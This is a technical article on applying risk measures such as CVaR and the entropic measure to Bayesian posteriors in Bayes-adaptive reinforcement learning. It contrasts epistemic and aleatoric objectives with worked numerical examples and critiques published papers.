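# Risk measures over Bayesian posteriors in Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning

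## Beliefs over environments and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. In the Bayesian version, the agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in and updates it as data arrive. It then usually looks for the behaviour with the highest reward, averaged over both the possible environments and the chance events within each one. This average can be high even when the behaviour does disastrously in a few of the possible environments. Some researchers therefore replace the average with a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number and can give bad outcomes more weight than the mean does. These risk measures come mostly from mathematical finance.

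### A known environment, then an unknown one

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as a running example. The state describes the customer and the contents of the cart, an action shows the customer a product, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

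A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed so far. The return is the total reward over an episode, sometimes with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. Even with a fixed policy in a fully known MDP, the return is random. The ordinary goal is to maximise its expected value, and when the agent knows $P$ it can compute the best achievable value of each state from the Bellman equation,

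$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

An agent that does not know $P$ can hold beliefs about it. A model is one fully specified candidate for the environment. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each model a probability, and after seeing data $D$ it updates to a posterior by Bayes' rule, $P(m|D) \propto P(D|m)\,P(m)$. This shifts probability toward the models under which the data were more likely.

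Suppose a repeated bet wins with unknown probability $\theta$, so that each value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is a model. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. With $a=b=1$ the density is flat. If the first bet wins, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by $\theta$, which gives Beta(2,1) with mean 2/3. If it loses, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $1-\theta$, which gives Beta(1,2) with mean 1/3. In general, each win adds 1 to $a$ and each loss adds 1 to $b$.

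The counts determine the spread of the posterior as well as its mean. After seven wins and three losses, the flat prior becomes Beta(8,4), which has the same mean as Beta(2,1), 2/3, but a standard deviation of about 0.13 rather than 0.24. An agent that considers only the average result of the next bet treats these two beliefs alike, but a risk measure applied to the posterior can assign them different values.

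The Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose for transitions between many states. Each state and action has one count per possible next state, and each observed transition adds one to the matching count.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

An agent's actions affect what it will know later, so a good plan has to account for future learning. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) does this by making the belief part of the state. The standard reference is Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), which calls the augmented states "hyperstates".

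Write $\phi$ for the table of Dirichlet counts, and suppose for simplicity that the agent knows the rewards. A hyperstate is a pair $(s,\phi)$. When the agent takes action $a$, it lands in $s'$ with probability

$$\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}},$$

and the count for that transition goes up by one. The fraction is the transition probability averaged over the posterior. The change in the counts involves no further chance, because the observed transition fixes it. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, put the whole history $h$ of states and actions in place of the counts, with the same averaging rule, $\int T(s,a,s')\,P(T|h)\,dT$, where $T$ ranges over the possible transition functions. The two versions agree because the history, together with the prior, determines the posterior. Either way the result is an MDP, and the Bellman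 equation applies to it unchanged. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws the consequence: the optimal value function on hyperstates already defines the optimal way to learn.

A small case shows how. Let the agent face the bet above for two rounds with a flat prior. A win pays 15, a loss costs 18, and passing pays 0. The environment has only one state, so the belief and the number of rounds left make up the entire hyperstate. A single bet has expected reward $\tfrac12\cdot 15 - \tfrac12\cdot 18 = -1.5$, and an agent with one round to play should pass. With two rounds the sums come out differently:

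- After a first win the mean of $\theta$ is 2/3, and a second bet is worth $10 - 6 = 4$.
- After a first loss the mean is 1/3, a second bet is worth $5 - 12 = -7$, and the agent passes.

Betting first is therefore worth $-1.5 + \tfrac12\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 0.5$, which beats passing twice. The agent accepts an expected loss in round one because it can use the result to choose its action in round two.

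Many reinforcement learning algorithms get this behaviour by adding a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected return in the BAMDP, needs no bonus. The maximisation over later actions happens after the observation, so the sum already includes the value of the information. For an agent that maximises the mean, the chance to react to a free observation can never lower the value of its best plan, because it could ignore the observation.

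An agent that has to learn $\theta$ still earns less than one that knows it from the start. The informed agent would bet only when $\theta$ exceeds 6/11, and averaged over the same flat prior, it would collect about 6.8 over the two rounds instead of 0.5. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note more generally that the Bayes-optimal policy earns less than the optimal policy for the true MDP, because it may have to use some actions to learn about the environment.

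The other drawback is computation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ reachable hyperstates at horizon $t$ for a problem with $|S|$ ordinary states, if every state can follow every other. Ten states and ten steps give ten billion hyperstates. Duff and Barto had already called the exact problem intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, a forerunner of the thesis, and Duff turned to Monte Carlo simulation and function approximation to avoid enumerating the hyperstates. The formulation has lasted longer than the early algorithms, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the BAMDP as the basis for agents that infer which task they are in.

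### Two kinds of uncertainty

The return in a BAMDP is uncertain for two reasons, which Rigter and colleagues distinguish with the example of an automated taxi. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is true. The taxi's navigation system starts the day not knowing how heavy the traffic is, and this uncertainty shrinks as the taxi drives around and finds out which roads are busy. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however well the system knows the city, such as delays at traffic lights and pedestrian crossings. The direct route through the centre has the best average time, but heavy traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make it extremely slow.

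The following numbers for the direct route are invented. The return is the number of minutes by which the taxi arrives before its promised time. The system believes the day is quiet with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2.

| Traffic | Lights | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Bad | 0.1 | −20 |
| Busy | Good | 0.1 | −4 |
| Quiet | Bad | 0.2 | 2 |
| Quiet | Good | 0.6 | 10 |

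The mean return is 4. More driving can move the 0.8 probability towards 1 or 0, but the lights remain a 50-50 chance on a busy day. A risk measure can be applied to the model uncertainty alone, to all four outcomes together, or in other ways. The calculations below apply it to all four outcomes together.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The value at risk of a return $Z$, written $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$, is the smallest value $z$ for which the probability of a return of $z$ or less is at least $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the tail fraction, the share of worst cases that matter to the agent. For the taxi with $\alpha = 0.25$, the two worst outcomes have total probability 0.2 and the third brings the total to 0.4, so the value at risk is the third outcome's return, 2. A drawback of this measure is that it would still be 2 if the worst outcome were −200 instead of −20.

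Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the tail instead of reading off its edge. Rigter and colleagues define it as the mean of the values at risk at all tail fractions $p$ up to $\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_p(Z)\,\frac{dp}{\alpha} .$$ For a continuous distribution this equals the mean of $Z$ given that $Z$ is at or below its value at risk. With a handful of outcomes some care is needed, because the edge of the tail usually falls inside one of them. The worst quarter of the taxi's cases consists of all of the −20 outcome (0.1), all of the −4 outcome (0.1), and 0.05 out of the 0.2 that belongs to the return of 2. Hence

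$$\text{CVaR}_{0.25} = \frac{0.1(-20) + 0.1(-4) + 0.05(2)}{0.25} = \frac{-2.3}{0.25} = -9.2 .$$

The conditional mean of all outcomes at or below 2 is −5, which is the average of the worst 40 per cent and therefore CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$, not at the level used here. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, split an outcome's probability in the same way in an example with a 1 per cent tail. CVaR equals the mean, 4, at $\alpha = 1$ and the worst case, −20, when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less.

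Two other ways of writing CVaR do most of the work in algorithms. One comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who were choosing portfolios. They stated it as a minimisation over losses; for rewards it becomes

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_u \Big\{ u - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u-Z,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $u$ is a threshold, and the expectation measures the average shortfall below it. For the taxi, $u=2$ gives the correct CVaR, $2 - 4(0.1\cdot 22 + 0.1\cdot 6) = -9.2$. Thresholds of −4 and 10 give lower values, −10.4 and −14. The best threshold is the value at risk, so the optimisation finds the value at risk and the CVaR together. This form is useful because once $u$ is fixed, only an ordinary expectation remains, and a program can estimate it from samples. Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that one can optimise the CVaR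 of a decision by optimising over the decision and $u$ jointly. Their 1999 proof assumes a distribution without jumps, but the taxi's distribution has jumps. They extended the theorem to general distributions in 2002, and Howlett and Piantadosi (2007) gave a direct proof in *A note on conditional value at risk (CVaR)*.

The dual form replaces the threshold with an adversary:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1 .$$

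The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$ of its choice. No factor may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. For the taxi, the limit is 4. The adversary raises the probability of each of the two worst outcomes from 0.1 to 0.4 and keeps the return of 2 at 0.2, which leaves no probability for the return of 10. The mean under the new probabilities is again $-9.2$, since $0.4(-20)+0.4(-4)+0.2(2) = -9.2$. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore behaves as if its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$ in the most damaging direction.

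### Coherence and the entropic measure

Which properties should a risk measure have? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called a measure that has all of them coherent. That paper, according to Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, started the axiomatic theory of the subject. For rewards, where a higher risk-adjusted value is better, the axioms are:

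- Monotonicity: if one prospect does at least as well as another in every case, its value is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to every outcome adds that amount to the value.
- Positive homogeneity: scaling every outcome by a non-negative factor scales the value by the same factor.
- Superadditivity: two prospects held together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, so diversifying never counts against you.

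Value at risk fails the last one. For example, suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing. At a tail fraction of 0.05, each has a value at risk of 0. Together they lose at least 100 with probability 0.078, so the value at risk of the pair is −100.

CVaR satisfies all four coherence axioms, as its dual form shows. Artzner and colleagues (2002) review the result that a coherent measure is the lowest expected value over some set of test probabilities. For CVaR, this set contains all distributions that increase no probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$.

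The entropic risk measure is the other one that comes up often:

$$\text{Ent}_\beta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big], \qquad \beta > 0 .$$

The exponential gives low returns much more weight than high ones. When $\beta$ is small, the measure is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst case. For the taxi, it is about 3.5 at $\beta = 0.01$ and −2.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. The measure is not coherent, because doubling the returns does not double its value. At $\beta = 0.1$, doubling all four returns lowers it from −2.4 to −17.7. A value of $\beta$ can therefore be interpreted only if the units of the reward are known, whereas a tail fraction of 0.25 refers to the worst quarter of cases in any units.

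### Costs, rewards and levels

Sign conventions and the definition of "level" vary between papers in this field. Some papers maximise rewards and others minimise costs, and a cautious level can be near 0 or near 1.

| Source | Outcomes | Cautious levels | Tail fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigter and colleagues | Rewards | Near 0 | The level |
| Artzner and colleagues (2002) | Values (high is good) | Near 0 | The level |
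| Rockafellar and Uryasev | Losses | Near 1 | 1 minus the level |
| Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* | Costs | Near 1 | 1 minus the level |

The names of the uncertainties also vary. Epistemic uncertainty is also called "parameter" or "parametric" uncertainty, and aleatoric uncertainty is also called "internal" or "intrinsic" uncertainty. From here on, all results are in rewards and tail fractions, even where the original used a different convention. Negating costs turns them into rewards without changing which cases are worst.

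The levels are easier to get wrong. Lin and colleagues run experiments at level 0.4, which is a tail fraction of 0.6 and quite mild. Their level 1 is the worst case, whereas a tail fraction of 1 is the plain mean. In the taxi example, CVaR is 0 at a tail fraction of 0.6 and −5 at 0.4. Given an alternative route that is always two minutes late, an agent would take the direct route if 0.4 is the level as Lin and colleagues define it, and avoid it if 0.4 is the tail fraction.

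## Where the risk measure is applied

The taxi calculations applied CVaR to all four combinations of traffic and lights at once. An agent with a posterior can instead be cautious about one kind of uncertainty, epistemic or aleatoric, and take the mean over the other, or it can be cautious about both. This choice can reverse the ranking of two policies even if the risk measure and the tail fraction stay the same.

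### Four objectives

Write $\mathbb{E}_m$ and $\rho_m$ for a mean and a risk measure over models, weighted by the posterior. Four static objectives cover the main possibilities:

- The epistemic objective, $\rho_m\big(\mathbb{E}[Z|m]\big)$, averages out the chance events within each model and applies the risk measure to the resulting expected returns.
- The aleatoric objective, $\mathbb{E}_m\big[\rho(Z|m)\big]$, applies the risk measure within each model and averages the results over models.
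- The pooled objective, $\rho(Z)$, first mixes the models into a single distribution, $P(Z=z)=\sum_m P(m|D)\,P(Z=z|m)$, and applies the risk measure to that.
- The composite objective, $\rho^{\text{out}}_m\big(\rho^{\text{in}}(Z|m)\big)$, applies an inner risk measure within each model and an outer one to the results.

Suppose that two models are equally likely and that every risk measure is CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.5. Option M pays 10 under one model and 0 under the other. Option C pays 10 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whichever model is true. A safe option always pays 4.

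| Objective | M | C | Safe | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0 | 5 | 4 | C |
| Aleatoric | 5 | 0 | 4 | M |
| Pooled | 0 | 0 | 4 | Safe |
| Composite | 0 | 0 | 4 | Safe |

M has an expected return of 10 under one model and 0 under the other, so the epistemic objective, which considers the worse half of the models, values M at 0. It values C at 5, because C's expected return is 5 under both models regardless of the randomness of the coin. The aleatoric objective reverses this ranking, because M's return is certain once the model is known, while the worst half of C's tosses return 0 under either model. The pooled objective values M and C equally, because each returns 10 with probability one half.

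The pooled and composite values agree here only because each option contains a single kind of uncertainty. Suppose instead that each model predicts a normally distributed return with standard deviation 4, and that the mean return is normally distributed across models with standard deviation 3. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the CVaR of a normal variable lies about 0.8 standard deviations below its mean. The epistemic objective therefore deducts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from the mean return, and the aleatoric objective deducts 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The variances add in the pooled distribution, as *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) shows for the value of an agent's next state. The pooled standard deviation is therefore 5, and the deduction is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The composite objective deducts 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6.

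The composite value can be higher than the pooled value. Suppose one model gives a return of −10 with probability 0.3 and 15 otherwise, and an equally likely model always gives 0. The worst half of the first model's outcomes averages 0, so the composite value is 0. The pooled value is −3, because the worst half of the mixture contains all of the −10 outcomes and none of the 15s. With the entropic measure, the composite and pooled objectives are identical if the inner and outer $\beta$ are equal.

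Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, prove that the composite of two coherent measures is coherent. They compare it with earlier methods that add an epistemic penalty to an aleatoric one. With coherent measures and their definition of the aleatoric term, this sum equals the aleatoric objective, so it only takes the plain mean over models. In a test on mixtures of 100 normal distributions, the additive estimate understated the pooled distribution's risk, as measured by CVaR. The composite estimate came closer, especially at tail fractions of 0.5 and below. But the test only measures how well the composite measure approximates the pooled one, so it gives no reason to prefer the composite measure to the pooled one. On a simulated highway with ten cars, their agent crashed less often with the composite measure than with the additive one. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian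 Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, extend composite measures to decisions over many steps.

### Repeating the same choice

Suppose the agent commits to one option for two rounds, with a fresh coin toss each round. M yields a total of 20 or 0, because the same model is true in both rounds. C yields a total of 0, 10 or 20, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The worst half of C's cases contains the 0 and half of the 10s, so its pooled CVaR is 5, while M's is still 0.

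The safe option pays 8 over two rounds and remains the best choice. Over a longer commitment, C catches up because good and bad tosses increasingly cancel out. At 16 rounds, its pooled CVaR is about 64.3, against 64 for the safe option and 0 for M. A pooled objective over a long return therefore penalises model error more than chance, although it has no separate term for either. The commitment matters in this calculation because the first payoff from M reveals the true model, and an agent free to switch could use that information.

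### The epistemic objective in reinforcement learning

Risk aversion over a policy's expected return under each model predates its use in reinforcement learning algorithms. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010. Under this criterion, the best policy is the one with the highest $y$ such that its expected return is at least $y$ with posterior probability at least $1-\epsilon$, which amounts to optimizing value at risk over models. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) gives a practical reason for this approach, which is that a high-confidence lower bound on the return makes an unexpectedly poor return at deployment less likely.

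Delage and Mannor showed that the general optimisation problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), which applies value at risk to disaster relief, points out that risk aversion is not the main cause, because even optimising the plain average is NP-hard when one stationary policy has to serve several models.

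Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, stated the epistemic objective for reinforcement learning, with a smooth utility function and two algorithms. They had applications such as autonomous driving in mind, where they regard the system as nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty as missing information. Their objective is the entropic measure applied to the expected return under each model:

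$$J(\pi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_m P(m|D)\, e^{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[Z|m,\pi]} .$$

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis write $\beta$ with the opposite sign, so that negative values mean caution. C has the same expected return under both models, so it is worth 5 at every $\beta$. M is worth 4.9 at $\beta=0.01$ and 3.8 at $\beta=0.1$, just below the value of the safe option.

Equation 3, the paper's general definition of the objective, mistakenly takes the expectation under the whole belief instead of under one model. As printed, the utility function receives the same number for every model, and because the function is increasing, the best policy is the risk-neutral one. The paper's later formulas condition on the model, as $J$ does above.

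Since exact planning over whole histories is intractable, the first algorithm, a form of backward induction, keeps a separate value function $V_m$ for every model. With $U(x) = -e^{-\beta x}/\beta$, it repeats these steps until the values settle:

1. For every model, state and action, compute $Q_m(s,a) = R_m(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_m(s'|s,a)\,V_m(s')$.
2. In every state, choose the action with the highest $\sum_m P(m|D)\,U\big(Q_m(s,a)\big)$.
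3. Set $V_m(s)$ to the value of the chosen action under model $m$.

The models share one policy but have different values for it. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model, the procedure reduces to ordinary value iteration, because $U$ does not change the order of the actions. Otherwise it is an approximation, for two reasons. First, the posterior stays fixed, so the plan does not account for the value of what the agent might learn while acting. Second, step 2 applies the utility in each state separately, whereas $J$ applies it to the expected return from the start, after averaging over the states each model might lead to.

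For larger problems Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use a policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises the objective. Their policy is a neural network with one hidden layer, and the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_m w_m\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[Z|m,\pi], \qquad w_m \propto P(m|D)\,e^{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[Z|m,\pi]} ,$$

with weights that sum to 1. A risk-neutral agent would weight the models by the posterior alone. The exponential shifts weight towards models in which the current policy does badly. For a policy that always takes M, with $\beta=0.1$, the bad model gets a weight of 0.73 and the good one 0.27.

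The program estimates these quantities by sampling models from the posterior and simulating episodes in each. It needs enough episodes per model to estimate the expected return well, because with only one, the exponent would contain that episode's return and the weights would also reflect chance within the model. After planning, the agent follows the new policy for one real episode and then updates its posterior, so it cannot use what it observes until the episode ends.

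They also define an epistemic CVaR, the average expected return over the worst fraction of models. Their formula selects the models in which the policy's expected return is at or below the value at risk, so their description of it as performance in the "least likely" models is a second slip. In the M example, both models are equally likely, and CVaR selects the one with a return of 0. It would exclude a very unlikely model in which the policy does very well.

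The first experiment used a small gridworld in which reaching the goal ends the episode, stepping into water gives a reward of -10 and every other move gives -0.1. A second, nearly identical grid had its goal elsewhere, so the agent could not be sure which grid it was in. Over about 100 runs, more risk-seeking agents lost more reward relative to the best risk-neutral policy. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing slightly in how often they fell into the water, though Eriksson and Dimitrakakis interpret the results as showing that risk aversion reduces exploration. They measured average performance, which would not reveal whether a cautious agent did better in the worst models.

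In the second experiment, an investor could take an option's current reward or wait, at a cost of 0.1 per step for up to 20 steps. At each step of waiting, the reward either doubled or halved, apart from discounting, and the probability of doubling was 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. The agent trained on CVaR and the agent with $\beta=0.001$ were overly cautious, while those with $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$ behaved much like an ordinary policy gradient. This is the reverse of the expected order, since a smaller $\beta$ should bring the agent closer to risk neutrality. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do not explain the reversal, but they acknowledge that their gradient estimates have high variance and that sampling models takes a lot of computation. The variance may be responsible. The reference policy had also trained on millions of episodes, compared with hundreds of thousands for the others. The paper's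 lasting contribution is the objective and the algorithms, since neither experiment shows that epistemic caution improves results in bad models.

*Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) keeps the entropic measure over models but uses it as a constraint. The paper classes this kind of objective as "soft robustness", which guards against a range of plausible models less conservatively than planning for the worst one.

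### Ambiguity aversion in economics

Economists had already formulated the same objective, to describe people who dislike not knowing the odds. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, rank options by

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[u(Z)|m]\big)\Big] .$$

The function $u$ describes a person's attitude to gambles with known odds, and $\phi$ describes their attitude to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which odds apply. If $\phi$ is linear, the person maximizes ordinary expected utility, and if $\phi$ is concave, they are averse to ambiguity. In the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion, only the worst model counts. In an earlier version, Klibanoff and colleagues derive $\phi(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}/\alpha$ for constant ambiguity aversion. With $u(z)=z$ and $\alpha=\beta$, this is the utility Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use in their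 backward induction.

The model accommodates a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportion. Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person may prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow". The first preference requires black to be more probable than red, and the second requires the opposite. An agent with the epistemic objective shows the same pattern. It prefers C both to M and to M with its payoffs of 10 and 0 swapped. An expected-utility maximiser with these preferences would have to believe that each of the two models has a probability below one half.

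### One attitude to risk or two

An agent that can choose its objective could treat the two uncertainties differently, and Klibanoff and colleagues defend extra caution about models. Someone might put the chance that a particular expert is the best informed at 20 per cent, yet trust that figure much less than the 20 per cent chance in a lottery with known odds. Such a person may reasonably be more careful when relying on the figure for the expert.

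*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) gives a different example. A policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent but does not know the true income distribution. Taking the worst 5 per cent of a mixture of all candidate distributions would conflate poverty with pessimism in the forecasts. Han and colleagues prefer a composite objective, which takes the poorest 5 per cent within each distribution and then the worst half of the distributions. The example is a good argument for keeping the inner calculation separate, since the poorest 5 per cent are real people under any forecast. It is a weaker argument for the outer risk measure, because a policymaker who simply averaged over forecasts, which is the aleatoric objective, would still be looking after the poorest.

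The expected-utility reply starts from the identity $\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathbb{E}[u(Z)|m]\big] = \mathbb{E}[u(Z)]$, which holds for any utility function $u$. Averaging within models and then over models gives the same number as averaging over the pooled distribution. An agent with one utility function over outcomes therefore values M and C equally when it plays once, however risk-averse it is. The identity also shows that the left-hand side covers both kinds of uncertainty, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive only to the randomness inside the models. The argument supports pooling but not pooled CVaR, because pooled CVaR is not the expectation of any fixed utility function.

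Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. One of their examples, from their 2008 draft *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, uses the same urn. Before the draw, a person may pay 3 to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. The person then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets 10 on black or red. By then the payment cannot be recovered, and it affects neither the odds nor the prize. Yet someone who has Ellsberg's preferences, keeps to the original plan and ranks bets the same way after a flat deduction of 3 will bet on black if they did not pay and on red if they did. They direct the criticism at the smooth model too. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that makes sense when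 an opponent can manipulate the odds, and that people misapply it to urns nobody has tampered with.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the literature has failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but does not conclude that ambiguity is irrelevant. He argues that a rational agent seeks choices that are robust across the plausible odds. These choices depend on the available alternatives and may legitimately break the usual consistency rules.

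The result of separate treatment also depends on which uncertainties the modeller classes as epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper about engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models. Suppose someone tosses C's coin before the agent chooses and keeps the result hidden. If the modeller counts heads and tails as two models, the epistemic value of C falls from 5 to 0, although the agent faces the same payoffs with the same probabilities. The pooled value stays at 0.

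In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter and colleagues argue for a single risk measure on practical grounds, because a policy should avoid a bad outcome whether it comes from a poor model or from bad luck. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset, represents model uncertainty with several neural networks and applies the measure at every simulated step. On a currency-exchange task, they scored agents by the average of the worst tenth of runs. The full method with CVaR scored 64, a version with only one network scored 61, and a version without risk aversion scored 31. Most of the risk in that task evidently came from the random exchange rate. On robot simulations with no randomness, removing either the risk aversion or the extra networks made training unstable on some datasets, so caution about model error mattered there. The single measure worked in both settings, but Rigter and colleagues tuned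 its strength using trials in the real task, which an agent restricted to a fixed dataset could not run.

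## CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP

The pooled objective also works for an agent that learns while it acts. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the taxi example, Rigter and colleagues look for the policy with the highest CVaR of the total return in a BAMDP:

$$\max_\pi\ \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z^\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ chooses each action from the current state and the history, and $Z^\pi$ is the total return of an episode whose true model is drawn from the prior. The objective is static, meaning it applies CVaR once, to the total return from the start of the episode. In a known MDP, the best policy for such an objective may depend on the history, which a BAMDP already includes in its state. Earlier risk-averse work on Bayesian reinforcement learning used the expected return within each model. Rigter and colleagues believe they were the first to cover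 both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it with one risk measure.

### One budget for bad models and bad luck

In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. In a BAMDP, the probability of a given model and history is the prior probability of the model times the probability of each transition under it. Proposition 1 of the paper gives the adversary a factor for each of these parts. The factor $\delta(m)$ changes the prior probability of model $m$, and $\xi_m(s,a,s')$ changes a transition probability inside it. CVaR is the lowest expected return the adversary can cause, subject to

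$$0 \le \delta(m)\,\xi_m(s_0,a_0,s_1)\cdots\xi_m(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every model and every history of length $H$. The changed probabilities must still sum to 1.

The factors multiply, so the adversary has a single budget for making bad models and bad transitions more likely. The taxi example has two models and one step. A busy day has probability 0.2, and on a busy day good and bad lights are equally likely.

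| Tail fraction | Budget | Factor on a busy day | Factor on bad lights, if busy | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −9.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | −12 |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5 | 1.33 | −14.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | −20 |

For tail fractions of 0.2 or more, the adversary does best to use its budget on busy days to make those days more likely, because even a busy day with good lights is worse than any quiet day. Multiplying the probability of a busy day by 5 makes it certain, so any further budget goes to the lights. At a tail fraction of 0.1, the adversary uses its whole budget of 10 by applying a factor of 5 to busy days and a factor of 2 to the lights.

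A composite objective, with CVaR at 0.25 both within and across models, would give the adversary two separate budgets. The adversary could multiply the probability of a busy day by 4 and the probability of bad lights by up to 4. The value would then be −15.6 instead of −9.2.

As printed, Proposition 1 restricts the adversary slightly too much, because each $\xi_m$ depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the agent twice tosses a coin it knows to be fair, from the same state each time, and earns 1 for each head. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the CVaR of the total is 0.5. An adversary that must use the same factor on both tosses can multiply the probability of tails by at most $\sqrt2$, because the product of the factors for two tails cannot exceed the budget of 2. The expected return is then about 0.59. If the factor on the second toss can depend on the result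 of the first, the adversary can reduce the expected return to 0.5. The proposition holds for any fixed policy if the factors can depend on the history.

### A game over state, history and remaining budget

There may be infinitely many models, so an algorithm cannot choose a separate set of factors for each. Rigter and colleagues instead let the adversary change the BAMDP's own transition probabilities $T^+$, which already average over the posterior. They add a number $y$ to the state, which starts at $\alpha$, and the adversary's remaining budget is $1/y$. Each round of the game has three steps:

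1. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives $R(s,a)$.
2. The adversary picks a factor $\xi(s')$ for every possible next state. No factor may exceed $1/y$, and the new probabilities $\xi(s')\,T^+(s')$ must sum to 1.
3. The next state $s'$ occurs with its new probability, and $y$ becomes $y\,\xi(s')$.

Writing $h'$ for the extended history, the value of the game satisfies

$$V(s,h,y) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\,T^+(s')\,V\big(s',h',y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big].$$

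Suppose a radio bulletin reports the traffic before the taxi reaches the lights, and the tail fraction is 0.25. The adversary multiplies the probability of a busy day by 4, which raises $y$ to 1 and uses up the budget. The lights then keep their ordinary probabilities, and the expected return on a busy day is −12. The adversary multiplies the probability of a quiet day by 1/4, so $y$ falls to 1/16. The budget is then 16, which is more than enough to make bad lights certain, and the return is 2. The total is $0.8(-12) + 0.2(2) = -9.2$, the same CVaR as before.

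So $y$ is the tail fraction for the rest of the episode. After the bulletin, the plan uses the mean on a busy day and the worst case on a quiet one. The agent might choose differently if it replanned at that point.

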